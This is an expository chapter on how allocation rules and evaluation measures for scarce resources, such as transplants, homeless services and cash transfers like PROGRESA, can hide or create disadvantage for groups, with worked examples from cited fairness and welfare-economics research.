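The argument is hard to fault as advice to a self-interested person who accepts the health values, but the same reasoning also supports a rule most people would reject. If the two patients were equally healthy and one was much richer, the same person would choose a rule that saves the rich one. Anyone who rejects that rule already thinks that some advantages shouldn't affect whose life gets saved, and then has to explain why health is different. A defender of QALYs can answer that a health service exists to produce health. Harris can reply that the disabled patient needs a liver and isn't asking the hospital to produce a healthy spine.

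Another reply is that 0.6 is too low. Many of these values come from members of the public who imagine living with a condition, and people who have it often rate their lives higher. Raising the value to 0.9 would make ten years of the disabled person's life count as nine QALYs. But curing the disability for ten years would then add one QALY instead of four, and at a value of 1 it would add none. Disabled people would therefore gain priority for life-saving treatment but lose priority for treatment of the disability.

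### Counting added years equally

The measure in the last column of the table avoids this conflict. It counts every added year of life as one, whoever lives it, and uses health values only for improvements during years the person would have lived anyway. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, reports a measure of this kind, the equal value of life years gained, alongside QALYs. American law limits some uses of QALYs.

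Equal counting cannot distinguish between treatments that give the same person the same number of extra years at different quality. If one drug adds four years at a quality of 0.6 and another adds four years at 0.9, both count as four years, although any patient would prefer the second. An agency can also use QALYs to tell the drugs apart, but then it needs a rule for when the two measures disagree.

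It also doesn't help people whose disability shortens their lives. Someone who would live ten years after a transplant still scores below someone who would live forty, if every year is counted. The liver score's five-year limit removes that difference, because both people would survive all five years. Lifting the limit would therefore help many younger patients like Tom but could hurt others of the same age who have a second, life-shortening illness, so no choice of limit is good for both groups.

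### Heart policies learned from people's stated aims

Sometimes a group waits longer because of an explicit rule, not a prediction. Until December 2026, Britain placed children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children were waiting five times longer than adults, and that after pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give them much higher priority.

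Asking people about a policy's results before choosing its rules is one way to notice such consequences earlier. The newer American system for allocating lungs adds up weighted points for patients' characteristics, and its designers asked people which characteristics should matter more. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that this confuses means with ends. A person can say that urgency should count for more than age without knowing how that would change anyone's wait.

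They instead showed participants pairs of possible outcomes for the whole American heart system, covering matters such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplants, geography and equity. Each participant answered about 40 questions. From the answers, an algorithm worked out how much weight each person gave to each outcome, using the formula

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where each x is an outcome for the whole system and each w is its weight. The researchers combined the participants' weights and searched for the allocation policy with the highest total. The current American policy achieved 66% of what a planner who knew the future could have achieved, and the new policy achieved 95%. It also did better on nearly every separate outcome.

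The percentages measure success by the participants' weights, so they can't show that those weights are fair. Adding up outcomes also lets a gain in one make up for a loss in another. Suppose people give survival a weight of 0.8 and the transplant rate among disadvantaged patients a weight of 0.2. A policy that scores 0.90 on survival and 0.50 on that rate gets a total of 0.82. One that scores 0.85 and 0.65 gets 0.81 and loses, although it gives disadvantaged patients 30% more transplants. If the list omits a group's outcomes, as the liver score omits waiting times by age, the search can leave that group worse off without lowering the total.

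## How a good total can hide an unequal distribution

In the surgery example, using a single cut-off for everyone saves 97 men and 28 women, a total of 125 patients. A hospital that reports only the total would report the same number if its surgeons had saved 28 men and 97 women.

Economists usually design welfare measures so that the total depends on how much benefit people get, not on which people get it. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) lists this property, called symmetry, among the axioms that standard measures satisfy. Symmetry is useful because it stops an evaluator from counting a friend's gain twice, but it also means that the total doesn't show which groups benefited.

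Giving more weight to the poorest people doesn't make a total reflect which group they belong to. Suppose that, among two herders and two farmers, two people end up with monthly incomes of $40 and the other two with $90. Any symmetric total, meaning one that ignores who has which income, is the same whether both people on $40 are herders or one is a herder and one a farmer. This is true however strongly the total favours the poor.

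Most evaluations give no extra weight to the people who are worst off. Zambrano (2024), in *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment*, observes that academics, companies and policymakers still mainly estimate average effects. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* describes the same focus on averages in research on choosing whom to treat.

A better total can come with smaller gaps between groups. When Heidari and colleagues required their models to reach a higher level of welfare, on a measure that favours people with little, the gaps in error rates between social groups consistently narrowed. The effect on the share of each group that got a good result was less consistent and depended on the task. An evaluator therefore has to measure the gap rather than infer it from the total.

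### Tests that repeat the label's mistakes

Evaluators can also miss a disadvantage when they test a score against the same label that developers used to train it. This is why the hospital's cost predictions looked right for both Black and white patients, and why an agency with only recall surveys would have missed part of the welfare loss in Tanzania.

Testing a score on its own training examples can also make the results look better than they are. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, studied how a video site could trade some viewing for better content, using predicted quality scores for 39,817 YouTube videos. They checked their results on 541 hand-labelled videos, but called the check "likely optimistic" because they had also used those videos to train the quality score.

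An agency can solve this second problem with a fresh sample of households, because a model can't have memorised households it never saw. But if interviewers question the new households in the same way, the label's errors remain.

### The choice of baseline

Even an evaluator with correct outcomes for each group has to choose what to compare them with. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) show in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* that this choice can decide which group appears to be favoured.

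They consider agencies that offer several services, each with a limited number of places. Let u be a household's outcome with the service it received, u_min its outcome with the service that would help it least, and u_max its outcome with the one that would help it most. They define four measures:

improvement = u − u_min  
regret = u_max − u  
gain = u / u_min  
shortfall = u / u_max

Suppose a household has a 50% chance of staying out of homelessness after a stay in a shelter, 60% after short-term help with rent, and 80% after a long stay in supported accommodation. It gets the help with rent. Its improvement is 10 percentage points, its regret is 20 points, its gain is 1.2 and its shortfall is 0.75. A higher number is better on every measure except regret. (Despite its name, a higher shortfall means that the household came closer to its best outcome.)

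An allocation is fair by one of these measures if the measure has the same average in both groups. Improvement and regret can almost never be equal at the same time, and the proof takes two lines. For any household,

(u − u_min) + (u_max − u) = u_max − u_min.

The service it received cancels out. Averaging over each group and subtracting one group from the other gives

gap in improvement + gap in regret = gap in maximum possible gain.

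The right-hand side depends on the households and the services on offer, not on who received which service. If one group could gain three points more than the other on average, the gaps in improvement and regret must add up to three points under every allocation. An agency that closes the gap in improvement will therefore leave a three-point gap in regret.

Mashiat and colleagues also prove that the two measures can favour different groups. Suppose one group could gain three points more than the other but gains only one point more. It then has two points more regret, so it does better on improvement and worse on regret. Such an allocation always exists unless every possible allocation favours the same group on improvement. An agency could reach it by randomly splitting the households and places into two pools, then using a policy that favours one group in the first pool and a policy that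 favours the other group in the second. Changing the sizes of the pools gradually shifts the improvement gap from favouring one group to favouring the other.

### Families and single people in homeless services

Mashiat and colleagues tested this on 3,375 households that had received one of three services in an American city between 2007 and 2014. Emergency shelters offered a bed for a month or two, rapid re-housing offered a rented home for six months, and transitional housing offered up to two years of accommodation with intensive support. Caseworkers reserved transitional housing for people with greater needs.

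The outcome was the chance that a household would not return to homeless services within two years. A model fitted to the city's records in an earlier study predicted this chance for each household under all three services.

Transitional housing was the best option for 85% of households without children but only 16% of those with children, most of whom did best with rapid re-housing. The choice of service mattered less for households with children. Moving from the worst service to the best raised their chance of success by 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for households without children.

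Under the caseworkers' actual decisions, households with children had 1.3 points less improvement and 1.6 points less regret than households without children. A reader will conclude from the improvement gap that the city neglected families, but from the regret gap that it favoured them. The two gaps add up to −2.9 points, which matches the difference between 4 and 7 apart from rounding.

The same reversal occurred between Black and white men. Black men's improvement was 2 points higher than white men's, but their regret was also 0.9 points higher, because they had more to gain from getting the right service. The two measures conflicted in a similar way for households with and without a disabled member. Among people under 25, those with and without a disability had the same improvement but different regret, as the proof implies.

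Improvement measures how much better a group did than if each household had received its worst service, and regret measures how much worse it did than if each had received its best. Neither baseline is neutral. The city could not have given everyone their best service, since transitional housing was best for 68% of households and places were scarce. The worst of the three services is not the same as no help, so improvement doesn't measure the system's full effect on any household.

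Both measures can also look good for a group that no service helps. If a household has a 30% chance of success under all three services, its regret is zero whichever one it gets. Amina, who was too ill to use a grant, would also have zero regret if the agency offered her a choice of grants.

The estimates are less certain than the proof. Someone who moves to another city or gives up asking for help counts as a success because they don't return. The best and worst services are also the highest and lowest of three predictions, and random errors widen the gap between them. If the model's predictions were noisier for single people than for families, part of the difference between 7 and 4 points would come from the noise.

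### Differences and ratios

Evaluators who agree on a baseline can still disagree about whether to subtract it or divide by it. If one group's chance of success rises from 20% to 40% and another's from 60% to 80%, both improve by 20 points, but the first group's chance doubles while the second's rises by a third. Mashiat and colleagues call the difference "improvement" and the ratio "gain". In a simplified setting where groups differ only in how many people start low or high, they prove that groups can have both equal improvement and equal gain only if they have the same mix of starting points or everyone gets the service that helps them least.

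One of their simulations puts all four measures side by side. It has 3,000 people, half in each group, and 1,000 places in each of three services. The average outcomes are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in group A and 0.40, 0.50 and 0.63 in group B. If a lottery assigns the places, these averages imply roughly the following results:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group that looks favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
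| Improvement | 0.10 | 0.11 | B |
| Regret | 0.10 | 0.12 | A |
| Gain | 1.50 | 1.28 | A |
| Shortfall | 0.75 | 0.81 | B |

The lottery gives everyone the same chance of every service, yet the measures still split two against two. A gap on any one measure is therefore weak evidence that an agency treated a group unfairly. An agency can also easily choose the measure that suits it after seeing the results.

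### Groups whose gains vary more

An accurate benefit score can favour one group over another even when both would benefit equally on average. In another simulation by Mashiat and colleagues, both groups had average outcomes of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 from the three services, but individual outcomes varied much more in one group. When the researchers chose the allocation with the largest total, 65% of the more varied group received their best service, compared with 46% of the other group. All four measures favoured the more varied group.

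A large total comes from matching services to the people who gain unusually much from them, and a more varied group has more such people. Suppose a programme offers one kind of help to two groups of 100. Everyone in the steady group would gain 10 points. In the varied group, half would gain 2 points and half would gain 18, so the average is also 10. If there are 50 places, the programme gets the largest total by giving all of them to the varied group.

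With 150 places, the result reverses. The programme takes the 50 people in the varied group who would gain 18 points, then everyone in the steady group, and leaves out the other half of the varied group. Varied gains therefore put a group at a disadvantage when most people can get help. Aid programmes usually have few places, so varied gains are more often an advantage.

The same thing happens when groups differ only in how much their predictions vary, which is why town households got about twice as many places as country households. If a benefit score is based on a trial with few members of a minority, the model may predict nearly the same gain for everyone in that minority. Few of them will therefore reach the top of the ranking, even if their real gains vary as much as other people's.

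### Working out welfare weights from a ranking

A group can also be ahead in the queue and still get less priority than its gains would justify. Hu and Chen's result gives the welfare weights that would justify a simple choice, such as funding Amina ahead of Dana.

Real rankings involve many traits and several outcomes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a method for such cases in *What Do Policies Value?* and applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. The programme paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, on condition that they went to the doctor or kept their children in school. Within poor villages, it used a proxy means test to determine who qualified.

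The government introduced the programme in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in another 186 two years later. This made it possible to estimate who gained. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate how much the transfer changed each household's consumption, children's sick days and missed school days, depending on the household's traits. On average, consumption rose by about 16%.
2. Write the value of paying household i as  
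 valueᵢ = wᵢ × (a + b₁·Δconsumptionᵢ + b₂·Δsicknessᵢ + b₃·Δschoolingᵢ),  
 where wᵢ is the household's welfare weight, each b is the importance of an outcome, and a is the value of paying a household regardless of its effects. The weight depends on income, household size, and the age, schooling and indigenous status of the household's head.
3. Find the weights that make the programme's actual ranking most likely. The model assumes that the chance of a household coming next in the ranking is exp(valueᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(value) over that household and everyone below it.

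The last step requires traits that affect how much a household gains but not its weight, because otherwise weights alone could explain any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues used details about who lives in the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, reasoning that officials were unlikely to value a family's welfare more or less because of these details.

### Indigenous households in PROGRESA

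PROGRESA gave indigenous households priority 60.6 log points higher than households that were similar on the other four traits, or about 1.8 times as high on the model's scale. Indigenous households also gained much more from the transfers, especially in consumption, so their higher priority does not by itself show favouritism. After accounting for those gains, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that a gain to an indigenous household counted about 16% less than the same gain to another household, with a 95% interval from 4% to 20% less (log weight −0.174, interval −0.225 to −0.042).

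They then calculated how different values would have changed the ranking:

| What the ranking is based on | Log priority of indigenous households |
|---|---|
| The programme's actual score | 0.61 |
| Gains of all households counted equally | 1.99 |
| Consumption gains only | 2.37 |
| Health gains only | −0.02 |
| Schooling gains only | −0.11 |

The last three rows keep the household weights estimated from the actual score. If the programme had counted everyone's gains equally, it would have put indigenous households much further ahead than it did. An auditor who saw only that these households were overrepresented among recipients would have concluded that the programme favoured them.

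The finding that indigenous households had no extra weight is firmer than the finding that they had less. The main analysis uses the logarithm of consumption, so a given number of pesos counts for more in a poor household. When Björkegren and colleagues counted pesos equally instead, the weight on indigenous households became positive, though it was still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. It was also positive when they assumed that consumption mattered much less. When they left consumption out, the weights were close to the raw ranking. The inferred weight therefore depends on how the auditor measures benefit, and that choice can also introduce measure bias into a score.

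The weights also aren't evidence of anyone's motives, because officials designed the score before the trial and couldn't have known how much each group would gain. The results apply only to three outcomes for families with young and school-age children in poor villages. The method would miss any gains from household investments that paid off years later.

Officials changed the score in 2003, and the new version implied a slightly positive weight of 0.062 for indigenous households. In 2023, Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 Mexican residents how they would choose between different households. The residents' answers implied a similar weight of 0.065.

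VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) points out that giving two groups the same priority may also hide a strong preference for one of them, if that group benefits much less. In the surgery example, treating equal shares of men and women means turning away a man who would gain just under 24 percentage points and operating on a woman who would gain 10. This is the best policy only if saving a woman counts about 2.4 times as much as saving a man.

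### When equality between groups misleads

A total can hide a disparity between groups, but Hu and Chen show that requiring groups to have similar results can also go wrong. They studied a model that gives each person a good or a bad label, such as eligible or ineligible, and measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who get the good label. In their setup, the developer looks for the most accurate model whose results differ between groups by no more than a set limit.

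Tightening the limit never makes the model more accurate, and Hu and Chen prove that it doesn't reliably help either group:

- A small enough change alters the model without changing anyone's label. The developer can report a fairer model, but nobody is better off.
- A larger change can take the good label away from some people without giving it to anyone else. The developer and both groups can end up worse off than under the looser limit.

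They also ran the calculation on Adult, a widely used set of census data, comparing women and men. As they tightened the limit, each group's welfare went up and down instead of rising steadily. Someone who always chose the model with the smaller gap would sometimes choose one that was worse for both groups.

Hu and Chen show that tightening a limit can cause harm, but they don't estimate how often it does. Their model has no fixed number of places, so a developer can meet the limit by finding fewer people eligible. For example, an agency that finds 60% of farmers and 40% of herders eligible can equalise the shares by cutting both to 35%.

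With a fixed number of places, both groups can't lose places at once. But they can still lose out if the agency equalises the shares by choosing badly. Consider three ways for the hospital to fill its 500 places for surgery:

| Policy | Men treated | Women treated | Men saved | Women saved | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 75% | 25% | 97 | 28 | 125 |
| Equal shares, sickest first in each group | 50% | 50% | 72 | 44 | 116 |
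| Equal shares by lottery | 50% | 50% | 56 | 28 | 83 |

The lottery doubles the share of women who have surgery but saves no more women, and it saves 42 fewer men. Both equal-share policies would score perfectly on a check that compared the shares of women and men treated.

Equal outcomes can also be misleading. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, one model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, while another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Under the second, four people are better off and one loses only 0.02. The researchers would pick the second because someone who didn't know which of the five they would be should prefer it. This argument is convincing if anyone could be the one who loses, but less so if that person always comes from the same group, and a symmetric measure gives both cases the same score.

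### Fairness limits as hidden weights

Rolf and colleagues consider an institution that maximises profit but must select similar shares of two groups. Its best policy is the same as if it instead ranked people by the profit it expects from each of them plus a welfare score, which is positive for members of the disadvantaged group and negative for members of the advantaged one. The tighter the limit on the gap between the groups, the more the welfare score counts.

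The surgery example works the same way, with lives saved in place of profit. Under a single cut-off, the team operates on anyone whose expected gain is at least 16.7 percentage points. To treat equal shares of women and men, it could keep that threshold but add 6.9 points to every woman's expected gain and subtract 6.9 from every man's. If it allowed the shares to differ by 20 points, the adjustment would be 4.4 points.

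Stating the limit this way makes it easier to judge. People who like the idea of equal shares may hesitate when they learn how many points the policy adds and subtracts, and people who oppose any adjustment may find 4.4 points acceptable.

But the translation can also misdescribe why someone wants the limit. A hospital might equalise the shares treated because it suspects that its estimates understate how much women gain. The 6.9 points would then be a guess at the size of that error, and wouldn't mean that the hospital counts a woman's life more heavily. Hu and Chen also acknowledge reasons to limit inequality that a sum of benefits can't capture. We can't tell which reason applies from the shares treated or the implied weights.

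### What an evaluation has to report

To expose a disparity, an evaluation needs to include several figures for each group as well as the overall total:

- How many people were eligible to apply, received a score and got help. People without a score disappear from any comparison of errors.
- The total and average benefit the group received, alongside its share of the places. The share alone can't distinguish a policy that saves 44 women from one that saves 28.
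- Average outcomes under the least useful service, the service people received and the most useful service. A reader can calculate both improvement and regret from these three numbers, so the evaluator can't choose a verdict by choosing a baseline. If the agency can also estimate outcomes without any help, it should report those.
- How widely the predicted gains vary, and how well the predictions match the gains seen in a trial. This shows whether a group is missing from the top of the ranking because its members gain similar amounts or because the model can't tell them apart.
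- Results on an outcome that doesn't share the training label's errors, measured in a sample that includes people the score turned down. Blood tests did this for recorded diagnoses, and diaries did it, less perfectly, for recall surveys.
- The welfare weights implied by the ranking, with their margins of error, under more than one definition of benefit. The sign of the PROGRESA weight changed with the definition, and a single estimate would have hidden that.

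All of these figures are less certain for small groups. Finding no significant gap among 40 people does not show that there is no gap, so an evaluation should report the range of gaps consistent with the data.

According to VoxDev, a local charity could calculate the weights implied by a proposed policy and present them at a public hearing without the government's permission. The method of Björkegren and colleagues works even if the charity knows only who qualified and not the full ranking, but the estimates are less precise. The charity would also need data on people's traits and a credible estimate of who gains, ideally from a randomised pilot. Few programmes run such pilots, and some, like Kenya's health insurance scheme, don't publish the weights in their formula.

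## What can be changed, and what each change leaves in place

An agency that finds a disparity can change the label, the objective, the allocation rule or the size of the programme. Each change addresses only some sources of disadvantage, so an agency that picks the wrong one can spend money without helping the group it is worried about.

### Replacing or combining labels

If the label is biased, the agency can train the model on something closer to need. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients the hospital's model selected. This change left in place any gap in who gets diagnosed. A better label also costs money, because someone has to run blood tests or collect consumption diaries.

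An agency with several imperfect labels can also combine them. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) does this for a programme that coordinates care for high-risk patients. It predicts several outcomes separately and ranks patients by a weighted sum of the predictions. Changing the weights could narrow racial gaps in selection much more than choosing among different models of a single outcome could.

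Combining labels, such as bills and number of conditions, reduces a bias without removing it. If a hospital bills nearby patients $3,000 per condition and distant patients $2,000, a score based only on bills ranks a nearby patient with four conditions ($12,000) ahead of a distant patient with five ($10,000). Adding more than $2,000 to the score for each condition puts the distant patient ahead. But when both patients have five conditions, the nearby one still ranks first, however much the hospital adds.

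### Letting communities set the weights

A proxy means test gives a roof or a radio whatever weight best predicts consumption. Many aid programmes instead ask villagers to rank their neighbours from poorest to richest, which lets them use their own idea of poverty but takes up their time. Follett and Henderson (2022), in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*, combine the two methods:

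1. A sample of communities rank their households.
2. A model assumes that each household's position depends on x·δ plus random noise, where x is the household's recorded traits and δ the weights. It then estimates the weights from the rankings.
3. The agency uses those weights to score households everywhere else, so most communities never have to hold a ranking exercise.

They tried this on 608 households in Burkina Faso, where three elected informants in each community did the ranking, and on 3,375 in Indonesia, where residents ranked one another at public meetings. The communities' weights differed sharply from those of a proxy means test. In both countries, people treated a good roof as a sign of wealth, while the proxy means test gave it a slightly negative weight after accounting for other traits. In Burkina Faso, having a member with higher education lowered a household's priority for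 aid and counted about five times as much as the average trait in the community model, but it hardly mattered in the proxy means test.

Community weights can remove a disadvantage that comes from defining poverty as low consumption, but they can create others. A retired teacher whose savings have run out would probably do worse under the Burkinabé weights than under the proxy means test.

The community model selected the wrong households less often than a proxy means test did. With the most training data, 41% of the households it selected in Burkina Faso and 26% in Indonesia were ones the communities had not chosen. When Follett and Henderson used a proxy means test to find the households with the lowest spending, 57% and 30% of the selections were wrong. These rates use different definitions of poverty, so they don't show that the community model finds more people who are short of money.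 Villagers' judgements may be easier to predict from data on roofs and cattle than consumption is, because villagers can see roofs and cattle.

Prejudice is harder to correct. If villagers rank a minority's households as less needy than they are, the model will learn that bias and apply it even in places that held no ranking meeting. Follett and Henderson address one form of prejudice, favouritism towards families connected to local leaders, by including the connection as a trait when they estimate the weights and then setting its weight to zero when they score households. In Indonesia the estimated effect was tiny and uncertain (−0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.34).

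An agency could treat ethnicity the same way, but only if surveys record it. Setting its weight to zero would also remove any real difference in need that the other traits miss. The method also has practical drawbacks. Follett and Henderson suggest collecting rankings for about 900 households in 100 communities, and people may be ashamed when their neighbours publicly call them poor.

### Giving more weight to the worse off

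An agency can keep its estimates and change what it maximises. If it values an income y at y^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), a small extra amount is worth y^(−ρ). A gain to person b therefore counts

(y_a / y_b)^ρ

times as much as the same gain to person a. This form is named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. If a consumes $100 and b consumes $50, b's gain counts twice as much at ρ = 1 and four times as much at ρ = 2.

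Engineers call the same family of objectives alpha fairness and write α for ρ. At α = 0 only the total matters, and as α grows without limit, only the worst-off person does. To fill a fixed number of places, the agency calculates how much helping each person would add to the objective,

Δ = [(b + a)^(1−α) − b^(1−α)] / (1 − α),

where b is now the person's wellbeing without help and a is the gain from it. It then selects the people with the largest Δ. At α = 1, Δ is log(b + a) − log b.

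Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, asked when maximizing social welfare produces equal results for two groups, one of them disadvantaged. If an agency starts with the people in each group who would gain most, it selects the same share of both groups only when the last person selected from each adds the same amount to social welfare.

Suppose that, when the same share of each group is selected, aid would raise the income of the last person selected from the disadvantaged group from 40 to 55, and that of the last person selected from the other group from 80 to 100. At α = 0, the person from the other group has priority, because a gain of 20 is more than a gain of 15. At α = 1, the disadvantaged person has priority, because their income rises by 38% instead of 25%. An agency that uses α = 1 would therefore select a larger share of the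 disadvantaged group than of the other. The two people tie at an α of about 0.45.

Chen and colleagues found this pattern in most of their simulations. In one, 60% of people were selected, the disadvantaged group gained somewhat less from selection, and the shares were equal at α = 0.83. If α = 1, a common choice in engineering, equal shares will often do too little for the disadvantaged group. The exception was a case in which selection harmed some members of the disadvantaged group, such as a mortgage that ends in eviction. Equal shares then required a larger α, and no α could produce them once the agency had to select people who would be harmed.

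They also looked at two other standards:

- Equalised odds, in the form they use, requires the same share of qualified people to be selected in each group. When places are fewer than qualified people, a smaller α is usually enough to achieve this than to achieve equal shares. When the numbers match, the only way to achieve it is to select exactly the qualified people, so it leaves no room for giving priority to anyone.
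- Predictive rate parity requires the same share of those selected to be qualified. When places are scarce, nearly everyone selected is qualified in both groups, so passing this test means little.

Both results assume that, within a group, every qualified person ranks above every unqualified one. Proxy means tests are far less accurate than that, so a programme using one could fail either test even when places are scarce.

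### What weights can't repair

Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, argue that agencies should maximise social welfare instead of correcting gaps between chosen groups. An agency can train a model for accuracy alone and then use its predictions to choose the allocation that maximises welfare, or it can train the model for both accuracy and welfare. They count it as an advantage that nobody has to decide which groups to protect, because maximising welfare tends to promote equity across all of them.

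The surgery example is an exception because the patients who gain most are also the worst off without surgery. Every value of α therefore ranks patients in the same order, and the hospital still operates on 75% of the men and 25% of the women. Giving priority to the worse off doesn't help women here, so someone who thinks the result is unfair to them needs a reason that refers to women as a group.

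Welfare weights also inherit any error in the score. The herders in the earlier example really consume $60 on average and the farmers $62, but their scores are $68 and $61. A dollar gained by a typical herder should count slightly more than a dollar gained by a typical farmer:

| ρ | Weight on a herder's gain, from true consumption | Weight on a herder's gain, from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
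| 2 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.72 |

If a biased score makes the poorer group look better off than the other group, an agency that gives more priority to the poor will give that group less relative weight. Measure bias can have the same effect. The widow consumes $100, and each member of the family of five consumes $80 by the per-head rule or $179 by the square-root rule. A higher ρ gives more priority to the poor. At ρ = 2, a gain to the widow counts 0.64 times as much as the same gain to a family member under the per-head rule, and 3.2 times as much under the square-root rule. No value of ρ can settle which rule is right.

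The agency could give herders extra weight to cancel the error, but it would need to know the size of the error. If it knew that, it could correct the scores themselves. A single group weight would also overcorrect for herders whose consumption the survey recorded correctly. Causal benefit fairness, which recalculates people's gains before ranking them, also depends on good information about what caused the gap.

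Even with perfect scores, weights have a cost. Giving the market-stall grants to the poorest applicants, for example, sacrifices most of the total gain.

### Quotas and separate cut-offs

If a group gets few places because the model predicts less well for it, an agency can reserve places for each group or set a different cut-off for each. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) show in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that the choice of fairness rule then matters a great deal.

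Suppose a town and a rural district each have 1,000 households, 100 of them poor, and an aid program has 100 places in total. The model can select 100 town households, 80 of which are poor. It can't distinguish poor rural households from the rest, so any rural household it selects has a 10% chance of being poor.

| Rule | Town places | Rural places | Poor town households reached | Poor rural households reached | Total |
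|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Equal places | 50 | 50 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Equal chance for the poor | 11 | 89 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The last rule, equal opportunity, requires the same share of poor households to get help in each group. It sends most of the places to the group the model has the least information about, because far more places are needed there to find each poor household. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that when groups have equal poverty rates, the share of members who get a place under equal opportunity is at least as large in the group with less information as in the other group. There is no useful limit on how many fewer poor households the rule can reach. If each area had 10,000 households and still only 100 poor ones, equal opportunity would reach about two poor households in total, while a single ranking would reach 80.

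Two suggested rules limit how many fewer people are reached than under a single ranking. When the two groups are the same size, proportional fairness maximises the product of their results. It reaches at least half as many people as a single ranking if the predicted chances are correct. Achievable equal opportunity compares each group's result with what the group would get if it had every place. With two groups, it also guarantees reaching at least half as many people as a single ranking. In the example, both rules give 50 places to each area.

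A quota changes how many rural households get help without improving the choice among them. When each area gets the same number of places, 45 of the 50 rural households that get help aren't poor, and 95 poor ones still get nothing. Collecting better data in the rural district would address the cause of these errors. Quotas also protect only the groups they name, so poor widows could still lose out within both areas.

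### Allowing for uncertainty in each estimate

Most programmes treat a predicted income as exact. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* proves that, when the agency can vary the size of payments, some other rule does at least as well as this one in every situation and better in some. The measure of performance is how far incomes end up from the poverty line, with large distances counted more heavily.

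The proposed rule moves each prediction towards what is typical in the population, and moves uncertain predictions further. If incomes follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and a prediction ŷ has a standard error s, the adjusted estimate is

μ + k(ŷ − μ), where k = τ² / (τ² + s²).

In an example with a poverty line of $100, a mean of $120 and a τ of $30, two households both have a predicted income of $40, so a conventional rule treats each as $60 short. If s is $15 for the first household, its adjusted income is $56 and its shortfall is $44. If s is $30 for the second, its adjusted income is $80 and its shortfall is $20. The agency then sets payments from the adjusted shortfalls, reducing them all by the same amount to stay within the budget. This example assumes that incomes follow a bell curve, but the actual method estimates the shape of the income distribution.

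In simulations for nine African countries, this rule reached 12.3% of poor people, compared with 7.0% for the conventional rule, using the same predictions and budget. It did this mostly by making smaller payments to more people. The share of the budget that went to people who weren't poor hardly changed, at about 19%, but the share wasted on raising poor people past the poverty line fell from 10.6% to 4.7%. The conventional rule lifted more people out of poverty because it made fewer, larger payments.

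The simulations don't compare groups, but the formula could disadvantage households unlike most of those in the survey. The standard error measures how much a prediction would change if the agency had surveyed a different sample, so it tends to be larger for these households. If the survey reached few herders, a herder predicted to be very poor would get a smaller payment than a farmer with the same prediction. The agency would be right to be less sure about the herder, but the herder would get less because of the agency's own choice of whom to survey.

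### Training the prediction and the allocation together

Developers usually train a model to be accurate, then decide how to use it. They can instead train it to produce good decisions, which makes errors near the cut-off matter more than errors elsewhere. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) tested whether this kind of training is fair to both groups, using the released data on 48,784 hospital patients, 11.4% of them Black.

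The model predicted how much each patient would benefit from care, and the allocation then maximised an alpha-fair objective across the Black and non-Black groups. Wang and Chen varied what they trained the model to do. The table gives results for their largest model at α = 2:

| Trained for | Shortfall from the best possible allocation | Gap in prediction error between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13.9% | 21 |
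| Good decisions | 12.9% | 71 |
| Good decisions and accuracy | 12.9% | 27 |
| Good decisions and equal errors | 12.9% | 27 |

Training only for good decisions slightly improved the allocation but more than tripled the gap in error between groups. Adding a goal of either accuracy or equal errors removed most of that increase without worsening the allocation. With a simple linear model, combining good decisions and accuracy helped much more than accuracy alone, cutting the shortfall from 19.3% to 13.0%. In a second experiment on invented data, where one group's outcomes were noisier, the equal-errors goal reduced the gap more than the accuracy goal did.

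The gap measures the size of the errors but not their direction. A model that underestimates every Black patient's benefit by ten points and overestimates every other patient's by ten has a gap of zero, although it would push Black patients down any ranking by predicted benefit. The benefits are also artificial values that Wang and Chen constructed from chronic conditions and avoidable costs, so any bias in who gets diagnosed is in both the training and test data.

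### Spending on places instead of accuracy

An agency can also leave the score unchanged and help more people. According to Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, an agency has the right balance between helping more people and collecting more data when an extra dollar would do as much good spent on either. In their Ethiopian simulation, a transfer costs about eight times as much as a scorecard, so an extra transfer has to do about eight times as much good as an extra scorecard to meet that test.

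Scorecards for 20% of households and transfers for 5% was the right balance for reaching as many poor households as possible. At ρ = 3, the agency could do more good by moving money from transfers to scorecards. When the amount of data was fixed, a small budget did the most good when split into large payments to a few households, and a larger budget did the most good when split into smaller payments to many.

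In a second case, they used German records to predict which job seekers would be out of work for a year or more. Most of the benefit came from one kind of data, people's past dealings with the employment agency. Once the agency had that data, it gained more by supporting more people than by collecting more data.

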